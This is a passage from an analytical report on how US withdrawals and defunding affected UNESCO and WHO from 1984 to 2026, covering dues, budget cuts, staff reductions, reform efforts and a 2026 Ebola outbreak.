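UNESCO membership had few powerful supporters in Washington. At the time, Kroeger reported one argument against the pullout, that no single American constituency dominated policy on UNESCO as the unions dominated policy on the ILO. No one group could therefore end the dispute by changing its mind. The United States also lost little by staying out, because Americans could still take part in several of the programmes they valued. By 2001 the Heritage Foundation, one of UNESCO's harshest critics, conceded that the agency had moved much closer to American positions, but still argued that membership was not worth the expense.

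Britain returned in 1997, after a Labour government took office in May. The new foreign secretary, Robin Cook, called UNESCO a very important organization and said Britain should belong to it because of its wide international links. He did not cite a recent reform, and the change of government probably explains the timing better than anything UNESCO did that year.

Matsuura's reforms from 1999 removed more of the American objections. According to the State Department, he cut total staff by 25 percent, kept the budget flat in nominal terms and promised to close a third of the field offices. President George W. Bush cited UNESCO's reforms when he announced the American return on 12 September 2002. In the same speech he sought the UN's support over Iraq, which suggests that he also wanted to show goodwill towards the UN. GAO reported six months later that the latest reforms were still at an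 early stage.

Congress remained divided over funding UNESCO. The House voted 279 to 145 against removing the money, but a Senate committee did not consider UNESCO reformed and deleted the $71.4 million request, which included $5.5 million for the working capital fund. The United States rejoined on 1 October 2003, before Congress had passed the appropriation. Nine days later it won a seat on the Executive Board. It paid its dues until 2011.

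Many observers, including the US government, credit UNESCO with successful reforms between 1984 and 2003 (Blanchfield and Browne, 2013, *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*). That judgement is fair, but it doesn't establish that the US withdrawal caused the reforms. The withdrawal probably helped once Mayor was in charge. If reform had been the only condition for returning, the United States could have rejoined by 1995.

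### What continued and what moved elsewhere

The United States continued to take part in World Heritage listing, UNESCO's best-known work. A separate treaty governs it, and a country can sit on the World Heritage Committee without belonging to UNESCO. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, which coordinates marine research, is also open to any country that belongs to a UN organization. UNESCO's secretariat complained that this arrangement was unfair because the remaining members would pay for staff whose services the United States used for free.

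Only UNESCO members could sit on the governing councils of other science programmes, including those on water and ecological reserves. The United States kept an observer mission in Paris and gave about $4 million in 1990–91, mainly for science. That was less than a twentieth of what it would have owed in dues for 1986–87.

The United States did less to replace UNESCO's work than it had planned. In 1984 the State Department said it would spend the $47 million it saved by leaving on similar work through 18 American and international agencies. The National Academy of Sciences warned that no single body could replace UNESCO in science, and estimated that the programmes most important to the United States needed $14 million in interim funding. American scientific and educational organizations later criticized the low funding of the substitutes. When the United States returned, supporters of membership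 could still argue that nobody had built a comparable organization.

UNESCO lost more influence in education. Nicholas Burnett, who ran its education work from 2007 to 2009, describes the decline in *How to Develop the UNESCO the World Needs* (2010). Governments wanting to compare their schools with those of other countries increasingly turned to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The World Bank lent money for universities and advised on early reading, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, supported programmes for young children. Intellectual leadership on anything beyond basic education had passed mainly to the OECD and the World Bank.

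Burnett dates the deterioration from the 1970s and attributes it to political disputes, pressure from governments to hire their own citizens, and too little money, rather than to the American exit. The withdrawal probably made the shortage of money worse. As the budget shrank in real terms, salaries took up a larger share of it, and by 2010–11 UNESCO had only about $19 million a year of its regular budget for educational activities after paying staff and supporting its institutes. Burnett was arguing for more education funding, but his account of the spending squeeze fits GAO's figures.

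Education statistics are his clearest example. Everyone had once used UNESCO's figures to compare countries, but by the 1990s they were unreliable and late. A campaign mostly by outsiders led to a separate statistics institute within UNESCO, which donors supported with earmarked voluntary contributions. The institute restored the quality of the data, though its small budget limited how much it could cover.

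## UNESCO from the funding cut of 2011 to the exit of 2026

In 2011, eight years after rejoining UNESCO, the United States again stopped paying it. It remained a member until the end of 2018, rejoined in July 2023 and gave notice again in 2025. The defunding was harder for UNESCO to manage than the withdrawal.

### Two laws from the 1990s

The PLO applied to join UNESCO as a state in April 1989. Congress then passed two laws to discourage UN agencies from accepting it. As Blanchfield and Browne explain, the first bars American funding for any UN body that admits the PLO as a member. The second bars it for any body that grants full membership as a state to a group without the internationally recognized attributes of statehood. Neither law let the president make an exception.

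For 22 years, UNESCO's members put off deciding whether to admit Palestine. A country outside the UN can join UNESCO if the Executive Board recommends it and two thirds of the General Conference agree. In early October 2011 the Board recommended Palestine by 40 votes to 4, with 14 abstentions. On 31 October the Conference admitted it by 107 to 14, with 52 abstentions. The 107 were only 62 percent of the countries that took part, but the two-thirds rule excludes abstentions. Among the large Western contributors other than the United States, France voted in favour, Germany voted against, and Britain and Japan abstained.

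President Barack Obama opposed Palestine's admission but wanted the United States to stay in UNESCO and keep paying. He asked Congress for $79 million for UNESCO's dues in 2013 and said he would seek a waiver of the laws that barred the funding. Supporters argued that these laws were no longer relevant or effective. Opponents thought a waiver would damage American credibility and encourage Palestine to apply to other agencies. Their argument had merit, because a threat to cut off funding deters other agencies only if Washington carries it out. But UNESCO could not get the money back unless it somehow reversed Palestine's admission.

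### A year's dues missing in November

UNESCO's budget for 2010–11 was $653 million, or $326.5 million a year. The American share was 22 percent, about $72 million a year. Blanchfield and Browne put the shortfall to the end of 2011 at $72 million also, which suggests that the United States had not yet paid anything for that year. UNESCO had already spent most of the year's budget, expecting the money to arrive.

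If UNESCO's spending was spread evenly over the year, it had planned to spend about $54 million in the last two months of 2011, less than the missing dues. Director-General Irina Bokova found $31 million in savings in those two months, which left a gap of about $41 million.

The budget for 2012–13 was again $653 million, and American dues would have covered about $144 million of it. Adding the $41 million makes $185 million, close to UNESCO's estimate that it had to cut $188 million, or 28.9 percent. The cut was larger than the American share of dues, which was 22 percent, because the United States stopped paying so late in a budget period.

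UNESCO cut staff, trimmed programmes, and postponed or cancelled activities. Gaeimelwe Goitsemang (2026), in *Review of management and administration*, calls the effect "immediate and profound" and describes prolonged austerity. Goitsemang is an inspector with the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews the management of UN agencies independently of their leaders.

### An emergency fund for projects

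Bokova set up an emergency fund that took donations from governments, institutions and individuals. By August 2012, according to UNESCO's report on its cash position, the fund had received $38.7 million and had pledges of another $27.8 million. Among the largest donors were Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Turkey, which had all voted to admit Palestine.

The $66.5 million pledged would cover 35 percent of the $188 million cut even if every donor paid in full. The money already received covered 21 percent. Substitute donors had filled only about 16 percent of the ILO's gap in 1978–79. UNESCO did better, probably because several wealthy governments had a political reason to show that the vote would not ruin UNESCO. That reason was strongest in the first year. Bokova called the remaining shortfall "enormous" and warned that emergency donations were not a long-term solution.

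She also asked members to raise the working capital fund from $30 million to $65 million. By May 2012 they had donated $117,000. Few governments seem to have wanted to give money to a reserve that would cover another government's unpaid dues. The emergency fund, by contrast, was for "priority programs and reform initiatives", so its donors could point to something they had paid for.

### A member that did not pay

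UNESCO kept counting American dues in its official budget because the United States was still a member, as Eckhard, Patz and Schmidt point out in their study of the crisis. The members had approved $653 million for 2012–13, but UNESCO could plan to spend only about $465 million.

The scale of assessments still allotted 22 percent of dues to the United States, so no other member's dues covered the gap. Nobody knew how long the gap would last, because Obama was asking Congress for the money every year. A manager who closed a programme in 2012 might have regretted it if Congress had relented in 2013. After the exit of 1984, by contrast, UNESCO knew that the American dues had ended and could put a matching amount of work in reserve.

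Meanwhile, the United States' debt grew to about $600 million by the time it left, roughly the sum of $72 million in dues for 2011 and slightly under $80 million for each of the next seven years. It had lost its vote in the General Conference in 2013, as NE Global's *United States to again withdraw from UNESCO* notes, because its arrears had passed the two-year limit.

American diplomats had stayed active in the meantime. In January 2012 they led a failed attempt to remove Syria from a committee that reviews how states apply UNESCO's human rights conventions. That summer they failed to stop the World Heritage Committee from listing the Church of the Nativity in Bethlehem as a Palestinian site in danger. The unpaid dues probably did not cause either defeat, since the United States had lost similar votes when it was paying, but owing money to the whole membership probably did not help either.

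### Two reform efforts that did not meet

UNESCO was already supposed to be reforming when the United States stopped paying in 2011. An independent evaluation in 2010 had found that it had too many priorities, that its field offices were overextended and poorly staffed, and that evidence of its impact was mostly anecdotal. Its member states turned the recommendations into 87 action points. By August 2012, ten months after the funding cut, UNESCO reported that it had completed 23 of them.

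Eckhard and colleagues studied UNESCO's response from 2011 to 2013, partly through interviews with UNESCO and national officials, to learn why a crisis that made reform unavoidable produced so little of it. Some researchers hold that member states decide whether an organization reforms, while others give more weight to its permanent staff, who can advance or block a reform. At UNESCO, the budget crisis prompted major efforts by both. Eckhard and colleagues conclude that the reforms failed or fell short because states and staff did not act jointly or at the same time. To succeed, they would have had to recognize the crisis together, then coordinate what they changed and when.

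UNESCO's meeting schedule was probably part of the problem. Bokova had to find savings within weeks, but the Executive Board meets twice a year and the General Conference every two years. By the time governments could debate which programmes mattered most, managers had already made the cuts they could make quickly.

After the United States left in 1984, UNESCO barely reformed until a director-general who wanted change replaced one who didn't. In 2011 the director-general and many members wanted change, but a large, sudden loss of money did not bring it about. If Eckhard and colleagues are right, the suddenness of such a loss may itself get in the way of reform.

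### Japan's dues and the exit of 2018

After the United States stopped paying, Japan was the largest paying contributor. In 2015 UNESCO added Chinese documents about the Nanjing massacre of 1937 to its Memory of the World register, a list of important archives. Japan objected that it had no say in the decision and withheld its 2016 dues, just under a tenth of the total, until that December. It delayed payment again in 2017, when UNESCO was considering adding documents about "comfort women", whom the Japanese army had forced into sexual slavery. UNESCO postponed that decision, and Japan paid. In 2021 the members changed the register's rules so that governments could contest nominations.

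Japan gained far more by withholding its dues for several months than the United States did in seven years. Japan wanted a procedural change that UNESCO could grant, limited to one programme, and it kept its vote while it waited. The American laws set a condition that UNESCO could hardly meet, and American officials had no authority to settle for less.

In October 2017, the first Trump administration gave notice that the United States would leave UNESCO, citing the growing arrears, the need for fundamental reform and what it called continuing bias against Israel. Three months earlier, the World Heritage Committee had listed the old city of Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, as a Palestinian site in danger. Israel then gave notice too, and both countries left on 31 December 2018.

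The 2018 exit cost UNESCO almost nothing, because it had received no American dues since 2011. The exit even helped in one respect, since the American debt stopped growing and the members could adopt a budget that matched the money they expected to receive. The 2022–23 budget was $534.6 million, almost a fifth less than the $653 million of a decade earlier, before adjusting for inflation.

Audrey Azoulay, a former French culture minister who became director-general in 2017, started a new round of reform. Goitsemang reports that the General Conference endorsed 131 of the 134 recommendations from a working group of member states. The procedural changes, such as standard report formats and shorter meetings, mostly went ahead, but old arrangements and resistance inside the organization had left several of the structural changes incomplete by 2021.

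### The return of 2023

The laws of the 1990s barred any president from paying UNESCO, so a return depended on Congress. In December 2022 Congress allowed the president to waive them for UNESCO if doing so would help the United States counter Chinese influence or serve other national interests. John Bass, a senior State Department official, gave the administration's reasoning in March 2023. He said that UNESCO helps set standards for technology and science teaching around the world, and that a country serious about competing with China in the digital age needed to be present.

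In November 2021 UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence, the first such text to have nearly worldwide support. The United States had no vote on it. The recommendation is not binding, but governments can use it as a model for their own rules.

In June 2023, the members voted 132 to 10, with 15 abstentions, to accept the American proposal to return. China and Russia voted against. The United States rejoined on 10 July, but Israel has not come back.

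Washington also agreed to pay its arrears of $619 million in stages. The administration asked Congress for $150 million for 2024, to cover that year's dues and part of the debt, and planned similar requests in later years. Annual dues were about $75 million, so about $75 million a year would have gone toward the debt, which would have taken about eight years to clear. The renewed American membership will have lasted less than three and a half years, so most of the debt is probably still unpaid.

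The United States returned mainly because Washington had changed its view of how much its absence harmed American interests, rather than because of changes at UNESCO. Palestine was still a member, and the reforms that Goitsemang described were unfinished. The return was fragile because a new administration could come to a different view without any change at UNESCO.

### The notice of July 2025

On 22 July 2025, the second Trump administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO again. It called continued involvement "not in the national interest" in a statement quoted by Brookings (2025). Brookings itself argued that the United States would lose its influence on global discussions of science, culture and education. UN News reported that the White House objected to UNESCO's support for "divisive social and cultural causes". Jeanne Shaheen, the leading Democrat on the Senate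 foreign relations committee, warned in The National (2025) that China had gained influence at UNESCO after the previous exit. By early December 2026, Washington had not taken back its notice, and the exit was due to take effect on 31 December.

As in 1984, the departure falls halfway through a two-year budget, but this time the members prepared for it. In November 2025 the General Conference set dues at $342.7 million for 2026 and $267.3 million for 2027, according to the *Revised Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2026) of the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, UNESCO's ocean science body. The 2027 figure is 22 percent lower because it leaves out the two members that are withdrawing, the United States and Nicaragua. Nicaragua, whose dues are tiny, is leaving over a press freedom prize that UNESCO awarded to a Nicaraguan newspaper. As at WHO, no other member has to make up the difference.

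In 2025 the members also planned for the possibility that the two countries would not pay for their last year. In that case UNESCO would spend $534.6 million over the two years instead of $610 million. The lower figure is twice the dues for 2027, so UNESCO would operate as if the United States had left a year early. It also equals the nominal budget for 2022–23, before the United States returned. In 1984, by contrast, UNESCO had asked jurists whether it could still collect the second year's dues.

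The Conference added a one-off $31 million to soften the cut. Most of it came from money left over in an account for management costs, and $8 million came from advances the two departing members had paid into the working capital fund.

### From 22 percent to 8 percent

Azoulay responded to the notice by pointing out that UNESCO now depended much less on the United States. She said American money made up 8 percent of its total budget, compared with 40 percent for some other UN bodies. Voluntary contributions had doubled since 2018, and UNESCO was not considering layoffs, according to the English text in ifeng's *关于美国退出联合国教科文组织的声明*. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, describes this reduced dependence as protection against "America risk".

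The United States was assessed 22 percent of UNESCO's dues in both 2011 and 2026. The newer figure of 8 percent is its share of all UNESCO's money, including voluntary contributions, so it is not directly comparable with the 22 percent.

By a rough calculation, most of the fall in the American share from 22 to 8 percent comes from measuring it against UNESCO's total income instead of dues alone. The Brussels Times' *UNESCO had expected US withdrawal, but still regrets it* puts the American contribution at $75 million a year. If that is 8 percent of the total, UNESCO receives about $940 million a year, of which some $343 million is dues and around $600 million is other money. If the other money had stayed at about $300 million since 2018 instead of doubling, the American share would be about 12 percent. On these figures, only the fall from 12 to 8 percent comes from new money.

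The 8 percent figure may also be too low. IGCC gives UNESCO's budget as about $1.4 billion, and if that covers two years, the American share would be closer to 11 percent.

UNESCO would be much weaker without the new money, but there are limits on what that money can pay for. Goitsemang found that after 2011 UNESCO depended increasingly on earmarked funds, which skewed its priorities and made its programmes less coherent. He now considers voluntary contributions central to whether UNESCO can operate at all. Donors can also cut back at the same time. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission expects $22.3 million in voluntary contributions for 2026–27, 18.7 percent less than in the previous two years, so it is losing both dues and donations.

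### What the cut does to one programme

The ocean commission's accounts show how a loss of dues works its way through a budget. The General Conference has guaranteed the commission, which also helps run tsunami warning systems, at least 3 percent of UNESCO's regular budget, so it is better protected than most programmes. These are its allocations from the regular budget, in millions of dollars:

| | 2024–25 | 2026–27, if the departing members pay for 2026 | 2026–27, if they do not |
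|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12.1 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Everything else | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Total | 21.1 | 18.4 | 16.3 |

In the worse case, the total would fall by 23 percent, but the money for everything except staff would fall by 57 percent because the commission kept all 34.5 posts that the regular budget pays for. Regular funding for early warning work would drop from $1.09 million to $0.44 million. The commission hopes to raise another $3.4 million for that work from donors, nearly eight times what it would get from dues.

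Azoulay's statement that UNESCO planned no layoffs was therefore compatible with a severe cut. UNESCO also saved money by leaving posts unfilled. In early 2026, it froze hiring until the Executive Board approved the budget in April. An advance of $100 million covered four months of salaries and fixed costs. A quarter of the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's regular posts were vacant, according to its *Update on the Programme & Budget 2026-2027*.

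The commission asked for $1.5 million of the $31 million supplement and got $500,000. With that money, it expects 194 coastal communities to be certified as prepared for a tsunami by the end of 2027, instead of 180. A donor government could easily replace sums this small, but the commission would have to find one for each activity, every two years.

The same accounts show how much the commission gained from the American return. It had received only $11.2 million for 2022–23, before the United States rejoined, and even in the worst case it would receive more than that for 2026–27. This is partly because of the guaranteed 3 percent, and other parts of UNESCO may have fared worse.

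### UNESCO in 2026

Goitsemang's review is the most thorough recent account of how UNESCO is run. He found high vacancy rates, especially in the field offices, an outdated risk register, and inconsistent records of why managers chose particular candidates. Tension between the leadership and the Executive Board had eroded trust, and UNESCO had no electronic system for checking whether the Board's decisions were carried out. He concluded that UNESCO had to "move beyond managing institutional decline". He also expected the American exit to destabilize the budget, with education, heritage protection and freedom of expression among the areas most exposed.

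Some of his evidence comes from surveys and confidential interviews, which he treats as perceptions rather than proven facts. Few of these faults follow directly from the loss of American money. GAO found poor personnel records and weak evaluation in 1991, 20 years before the funding cut. The shortage of money probably made the vacancies worse, but it does not explain why UNESCO lacks a system for tracking decisions.

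The Executive Board discussed the review on 9 April 2026, according to the Joint Inspection Unit's *UNESCO Executive Board Discusses JIU Review of Management and Administration in UNESCO* (2026). UNESCO replied that it was already considering or carrying out many of the changes under its UNESCO80 reform plan. Later that month, the European Union backed the plan, including its merger of the science programmes to save money, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on the UNESCO80 Roadmap* (2026). The secretariat and an important group of donors at least appear to want the same reform at the same time. Eckhard and colleagues found that this was not the case in 2011–13.

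UNESCO had 194 members in March 2025, and no large contributor has followed the United States out since 2011. Doubts about its relevance are greatest in education, where, according to Burnett, intellectual leadership had passed to the OECD and the World Bank before the funding cut. The cut made it harder for UNESCO to regain that leadership. The budget approved for 2012–13 gave education $57.7 million a year, including nearly $32 million for staff, and UNESCO then had to cut that budget by more than a quarter.

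UNESCO still produces figures that nobody else has an obvious duty to collect. In July 2026 it reported that education had received 7.5 percent of development aid in 2024, the lowest share in two decades, and that aid to education could fall by up to 30 percent between 2023 and 2027. It also counted 113 countries that spend more on servicing debt than on education, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO warns of shrinking education aid, rising debt burden* (2026). It proposed that creditors let countries spend part of their debt payments on schools instead. Poorer countries lack $97 billion a year for education, about a hundred times UNESCO's income, so UNESCO can help only by persuading others to pay.

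Governments also still use UNESCO to agree on texts. In April 2026 its Executive Board unanimously adopted an action plan to protect schools and universities from attack, as The Peninsula's *UNESCO Executive Board adopts International Plan to Protect Education from Attack* (2026) reported. In September UNESCO's new director-general, Khaled el-Enany, offered the organization as a "true moderator" in the global debate on the risks of AI, in an interview published as Arab News' *UNESCO can be ‘moderator’ in AI debate* (2026). Unanimous plans and offers to moderate require very little of governments, so they are weak evidence of influence.

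The American decision to rejoin in 2023 is better evidence because it cost money. The United States could have stayed out and, in practice, owed nothing, but it agreed to pay $619 million in arrears, partly to have a say in standards for AI and education. Two years later, the next administration decided that this was not worth $75 million a year.

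## The World Health Organization: an exit reversed in 2021 and an exit completed in 2026

The United States has given WHO notice of withdrawal twice. President Joe Biden cancelled the first notice in January 2021, before it took effect. The second ran for a full year, and the US government considers its membership to have ended on 22 January 2026. The ILO and UNESCO lost mostly dues when the United States left them. WHO also lost large American grants, which came to $694 million in 2022, nearly six times the dues.

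### The notice of 2020

President Donald Trump suspended American funding for WHO in April 2020, about a month after WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic. He accused it of deferring to China and demanded reforms in a letter of 18 May. Eleven days later he announced that the United States would leave. His administration gave formal notice in July 2020, effective a year later, but President Joe Biden retracted it on 20 January 2021, his first day in office.

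The freeze seems to have done little lasting harm to WHO's finances. According to *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2025), an overview by the American health policy research organization KFF, the United States paid less than its dues in 2019 and 2020, then paid more in 2021 to clear its arrears. Its voluntary contributions fell to $105 million in 2020, the lowest in a decade, and rose to $694 million in 2022.

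In 2020–21 the United States was only WHO's third-largest contributor, behind Germany and the Gates Foundation. Both gave heavily to the pandemic response, so their contributions are weak evidence about whether anyone would have replaced the American money in ordinary years.

The United States came back because it had a new president. Biden reversed the withdrawal even though WHO had not met Trump's demands.

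### Higher dues

In 2022 the World Health Assembly agreed to make WHO less dependent on a few large donors. It planned to raise dues in steps from 14 percent of the base budget to half by about 2030. The base budget pays for WHO's standing work, such as setting health standards, advising governments and running its offices. It excludes emergency operations and polio eradication, which WHO pays for mainly through special appeals.

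Dues rose by 20 percent for 2024–25. The Assembly approved another 20 percent increase for 2026–27 in May 2025, four months after the second American notice of withdrawal. Ogunjuyigbe reported that the second increase would bring in an extra $90 million a year.

The 20 percent rise in dues made up for most of the missing American money. If the $260.6 million that the United States owes for 2024 and 2025 is its full bill for those years, and so 22 percent of all dues, members together owed about $1.18 billion. With the rise and without the American share, the remaining members owe about $1.11 billion for 2026–27, so WHO's income from dues falls by only about 6 percent if they all pay.

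The other members are paying about $185 million more over the two years, or 71 percent of the American dues for the previous two years. The ILO's donors replaced about 16 percent of its gap in 1978–79, and pledges to UNESCO's emergency fund covered 35 percent of the cut in 2012–13. WHO's members did better partly because they had agreed on the plan three years before they needed it. Their extra payments replace only dues, and the United States had usually given WHO more in grants than in dues.

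On the figures above, dues would cover about 26 percent of the base budget in 2026–27, not the 40 percent that Health Policy Watch reported. The share would have been about 34 percent if the United States were still paying. WHO is therefore probably further from its 50 percent target than that report suggests. Even so, UN News reported that Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus told the Executive Board in February 2026 that WHO would have been far worse off without the higher dues.

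### The order of January 2025

Trump signed an order to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. It revoked Biden's 2021 letter, stopped American payments and recalled US government staff who worked with WHO. Under the order, the United States also left talks on a pandemic agreement and would not be bound by the result, or by new amendments to the international rules on disease outbreaks.

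The order complained of WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, political influence by member states and the size of American dues. When the one-year notice period ended, Deputy Health Secretary Jim O'Neill repeated the first complaint, saying that Taiwan had warned of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan at the end of 2019 and that WHO had ignored the warning, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026).

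The United States stopped cooperating with WHO long before its membership ended. American officials had worked day to day at WHO's headquarters and regional offices. US government scientists had advised its expert groups and done laboratory work for it, and the United States had belonged to the network through which WHO sends specialists to outbreaks. Americans had also joined WHO's teams in West Africa during the Ebola epidemic that began in 2014, and in China in February 2020. By contrast, after leaving UNESCO in 1984, the United States kept an observer mission in Paris and continued to fund some of UNESCO's scientific work.

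The notice year gave WHO time to plan, but the United States had not paid its 2024 dues when the order came and paid none for 2025. In this respect the exit resembled UNESCO's loss of American funding in 2011 more than the ILO's in 1977, when the United States paid what it owed before leaving.

### A withdrawal that WHO has not accepted

In 1948, Congress required the United States to give a year's notice and pay its debts before leaving WHO. The United States gave the notice but did not pay the debts. KFF reports that WHO has questioned whether a withdrawal can be complete without payment.

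If payment is read as a condition of leaving, the United States is still a member, and its debt grows each January when new dues become payable. If the unpaid dues are instead read as an ordinary debt, the United States has left and owes a fixed $260.6 million, much as it would under UNESCO's rules.

WHO's members have treated the United States as both a member and a former member. They plan to suspend its vote from May 2027, which makes sense only if it is still a member. But WHO's budget assumes that the United States will never pay its dues. This combination is prudent because it keeps the programme from depending on money that probably won't arrive, and it would let the United States resume its seat under a later president without reapplying, just as the Soviet Union and its allies resumed theirs in the 1950s. KFF treats the United States as gone and counts 193 members.

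### Fifteen percent or eighteen

The United States was assessed 22 percent of WHO's member dues, but estimates of its share of WHO's total funding range from about 15 to 18 percent. KFF uses WHO's figure of 15.6 percent of revenue in 2022–23. The New Arab's *WHO to shed over 2,000 jobs by mid-2026, document shows* (2025) gives around 18 percent but does not specify the years or whether the figure is a share of revenue or budget.

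Both figures are plausible, because American payments and WHO's budget both vary. American payments ranged from $163 million to $816 million a year over a decade. WHO planned to spend $6.1 billion in 2022–23, but the final approved budget was $10.4 billion because money came in for COVID-19 and polio. A country that gives $1.2 billion over two years provides 18 percent of the $6.8 billion budget WHO planned for 2024–25, but only 12 percent of a $10.4 billion budget.

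The WHO's loss of 15 to 18 percent is similar to the earlier ones. The ILO lost between a sixth and a fifth of its income in 1977, and UNESCO lost about 17 percent of its planned spending when the United States, Britain and Singapore left.

### From $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion

WHO first planned a base budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–27. Because it did not expect to raise that much, it cut the budget to $4.2 billion, 21 percent below its first plan, and the Assembly approved the smaller figure in May 2025. With emergencies, polio and special programmes included, the budget for 2026–27 is $6.2 billion, 9 percent less than the $6.8 billion for 2024–25.

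Even the smaller base budget was not fully funded when members approved it. The gap narrowed over the following year:

| Date | Gap in the base budget | Share of $4.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | about $1.7 billion | 40 percent |
| November 2025 | $1.06 billion | 25 percent |
| February 2026 | about $630 million | 15 percent |
| May 2026 | $420 million | 10 percent |

The February amount is an estimate based on Tedros's statement that WHO had raised about 85 percent of what it needed. The November figure excluded about $1.1 billion of expected funding, some of it from deals that WHO was still negotiating. Part of the later improvement may therefore have come from donors signing agreements that were already well advanced.

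Between May 2025 and May 2026, WHO closed about $1.3 billion of the gap. If it had kept its original $5.3 billion plan, it would still have been about $1.5 billion short. Cutting the plan did almost as much to balance the budget as a year of fundraising. In November 2025, a WHO spokesperson said a lower share of the budget was unfunded than in previous years because of the smaller budget, higher dues and a fundraising round.

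In that round, WHO asked governments and foundations to commit money for 2025–2028. It has raised $3.8 billion in pledges, just over half of the $7 billion it wanted. The Biden administration made no new pledge before it left office. China, which now pays the largest dues, gave little beyond its dues in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

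The remaining gap looks larger if it includes emergencies. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reported that emergency operations were short by $553 million in May 2026, on top of the $420 million missing from the base budget. The combined shortfall of $973 million is 16 percent of the full $6.2 billion budget. A European Union statement that month, EEAS's *WHA79*, probably included emergencies too, since it put the gap at 15 percent when the base budget was only 10 percent short.

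WHO also has to collect its members' dues. By May 2026 they had paid only 70 percent of what they owed for 2025, leaving more than $184 million outstanding. If half of the American debt is for that year, the United States owes about $130 million of this and other members owe about $54 million. Nine countries had already lost their votes over unpaid dues.

### A quarter of the staff

WHO had 9,401 staff in January 2025. In November it projected 2,371 fewer by June 2026, a 25 percent loss that includes retirements and other departures as well as abolished posts. A spokesperson said the net reduction could be up to 22 percent, depending on how many vacancies WHO filled. The count leaves out temporary staff and consultants, and UN sources told The New Arab that WHO had let many of them go.

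KFF reports that WHO eliminated almost 3,000 positions, which it describes as 22 percent of the staff, between January and June 2025. The number and the percentage do not fit WHO's count of 9,401 staff, since 3,000 would be 32 percent of that total. The dates are also doubtful, because Sassmannshausen reports that the staff had shrunk by only 9.4 percent as of December 2025, with most of the reduction due in the first half of 2026.

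The most likely explanation is that KFF counted a wider workforce, including some people on temporary contracts, while its percentage matches the spokesperson's estimate for regular staff. WHO's figures are the better source for regular staff. By 13 March 2026 it had recorded 2,507 departures, slightly more than it had projected, though any new hires would reduce the net loss. It had abolished the posts of 1,232 of those who left. The rest, about half, left in other ways, and WHO had less control over which skills it lost with them.

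WHO cut its headquarters departments from 76 to 34, according to 林, and halved its management team. Remaining staff competed for fewer positions and sometimes had to move to another team or country. Panama's delegate told the Assembly that more staff were asking for psychological support. Raul Thomas, an assistant director-general, complained that governments expected the same results from a smaller workforce.

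The ILO lost between 4 and 9 percent of its staff after 1977, and UNESCO lost about 19 percent over seven years. WHO lost a larger share more quickly, though the United States had supplied a similar share of its money. The United States stopped paying its dues and its grants at the same time, and other governments were also cutting their aid budgets. Most of the ILO's project money, by contrast, had come through the UN Development Programme, which the United States kept funding.

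### Emergencies, polio and the regional offices

Higher dues protect WHO's base budget but do much less for emergencies and polio eradication. WHO's plans for 2026–27 include about $2 billion for these two areas, and it has to raise that money through appeals. The United States was a major donor to both, and nothing automatically replaces its contributions.

WHO also keeps a contingency fund to send people and supplies to an outbreak before donors respond to an appeal. The fund's target is $100 million, but in May 2026 it held less than $20 million, a historic low. Maria Van Kerkhove, who leads WHO's work on epidemics, called that level dangerous. An independent committee that oversees the emergencies programme warned that WHO risked giving emergency teams a low priority again, as it did after the 2008 financial crisis.

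The strain on regional and country offices is uneven. WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office planned to spend $534 million in 2026–27 but expected to receive only 80 percent of it, according to its slides in WHO's *Programme budget 2026–2027*. Money already available or nearly certain covered 60 percent. Botswana, speaking for 47 African states, asked WHO to preserve expertise in its country offices, where governments get most of their direct help.

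The United States is still a member of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) but is defunding it. PAHO serves as WHO's regional office for the Americas but has its own members and dues, and the United States is responsible for half of those dues. *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) reports that the United States has not paid nearly $135 million that has fallen due since 2024. PAHO has cut its budget by 17 percent and plans to reduce its posts from 1,042 to about 869.

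Trump's budget request for 2027 would end American funding for PAHO, which would lose half of its dues. That would be a far worse loss than any WHO, UNESCO or the ILO has faced. Congress can still approve the money, and more than 100 former officials from both parties have asked it to.

### Ebola in 2026

The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has been the hardest test of WHO's capacity since the American exit. The cause is the Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. By 30 November 2026 the outbreak had killed 6,025 people among 12,254 recorded cases, according to Euronews' *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000 in DR Congo* (2026). Only the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 was larger.

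Health officials found the outbreak late. The first known patient, a nurse in the north-eastern province of Ituri, fell ill on 24 April, but the virus had probably been spreading since March. When officials confirmed the outbreak on 15 May, there were 246 suspected cases. Think Global Health (2026) compared it with five earlier outbreaks and found that it was the largest at the time it became public, five times the size of the West African epidemic at the same stage.

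The delay has several explanations. The most common tests in the country do not reliably detect the Bundibugyo virus, and samples had to travel from Ituri to the capital, Kinshasa. Fighting and displacement made it harder to follow patients. Many critics also blamed American aid cuts. Atul Gawande, a former US official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the United States had ended its funding for Ebola surveillance in Congo and neighbouring countries. According to KRDO, the International Rescue Committee, an aid group working in the area, said that weaker surveillance had let the outbreak escalate.

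Those cuts probably delayed detection, but most of the money had gone to Congolese services and aid groups rather than through WHO. The late discovery is therefore better evidence about the effects of ending American aid than about the effects of leaving WHO.

WHO heard of a suspected outbreak on 5 May and, according to The Intercept (2026), issued an alert about many deaths in Ituri the same day, though it waited for laboratory results before identifying the disease as Ebola. The US State Department said it responded within 24 hours of learning of confirmed cases on 15 May, ten days after the alert.

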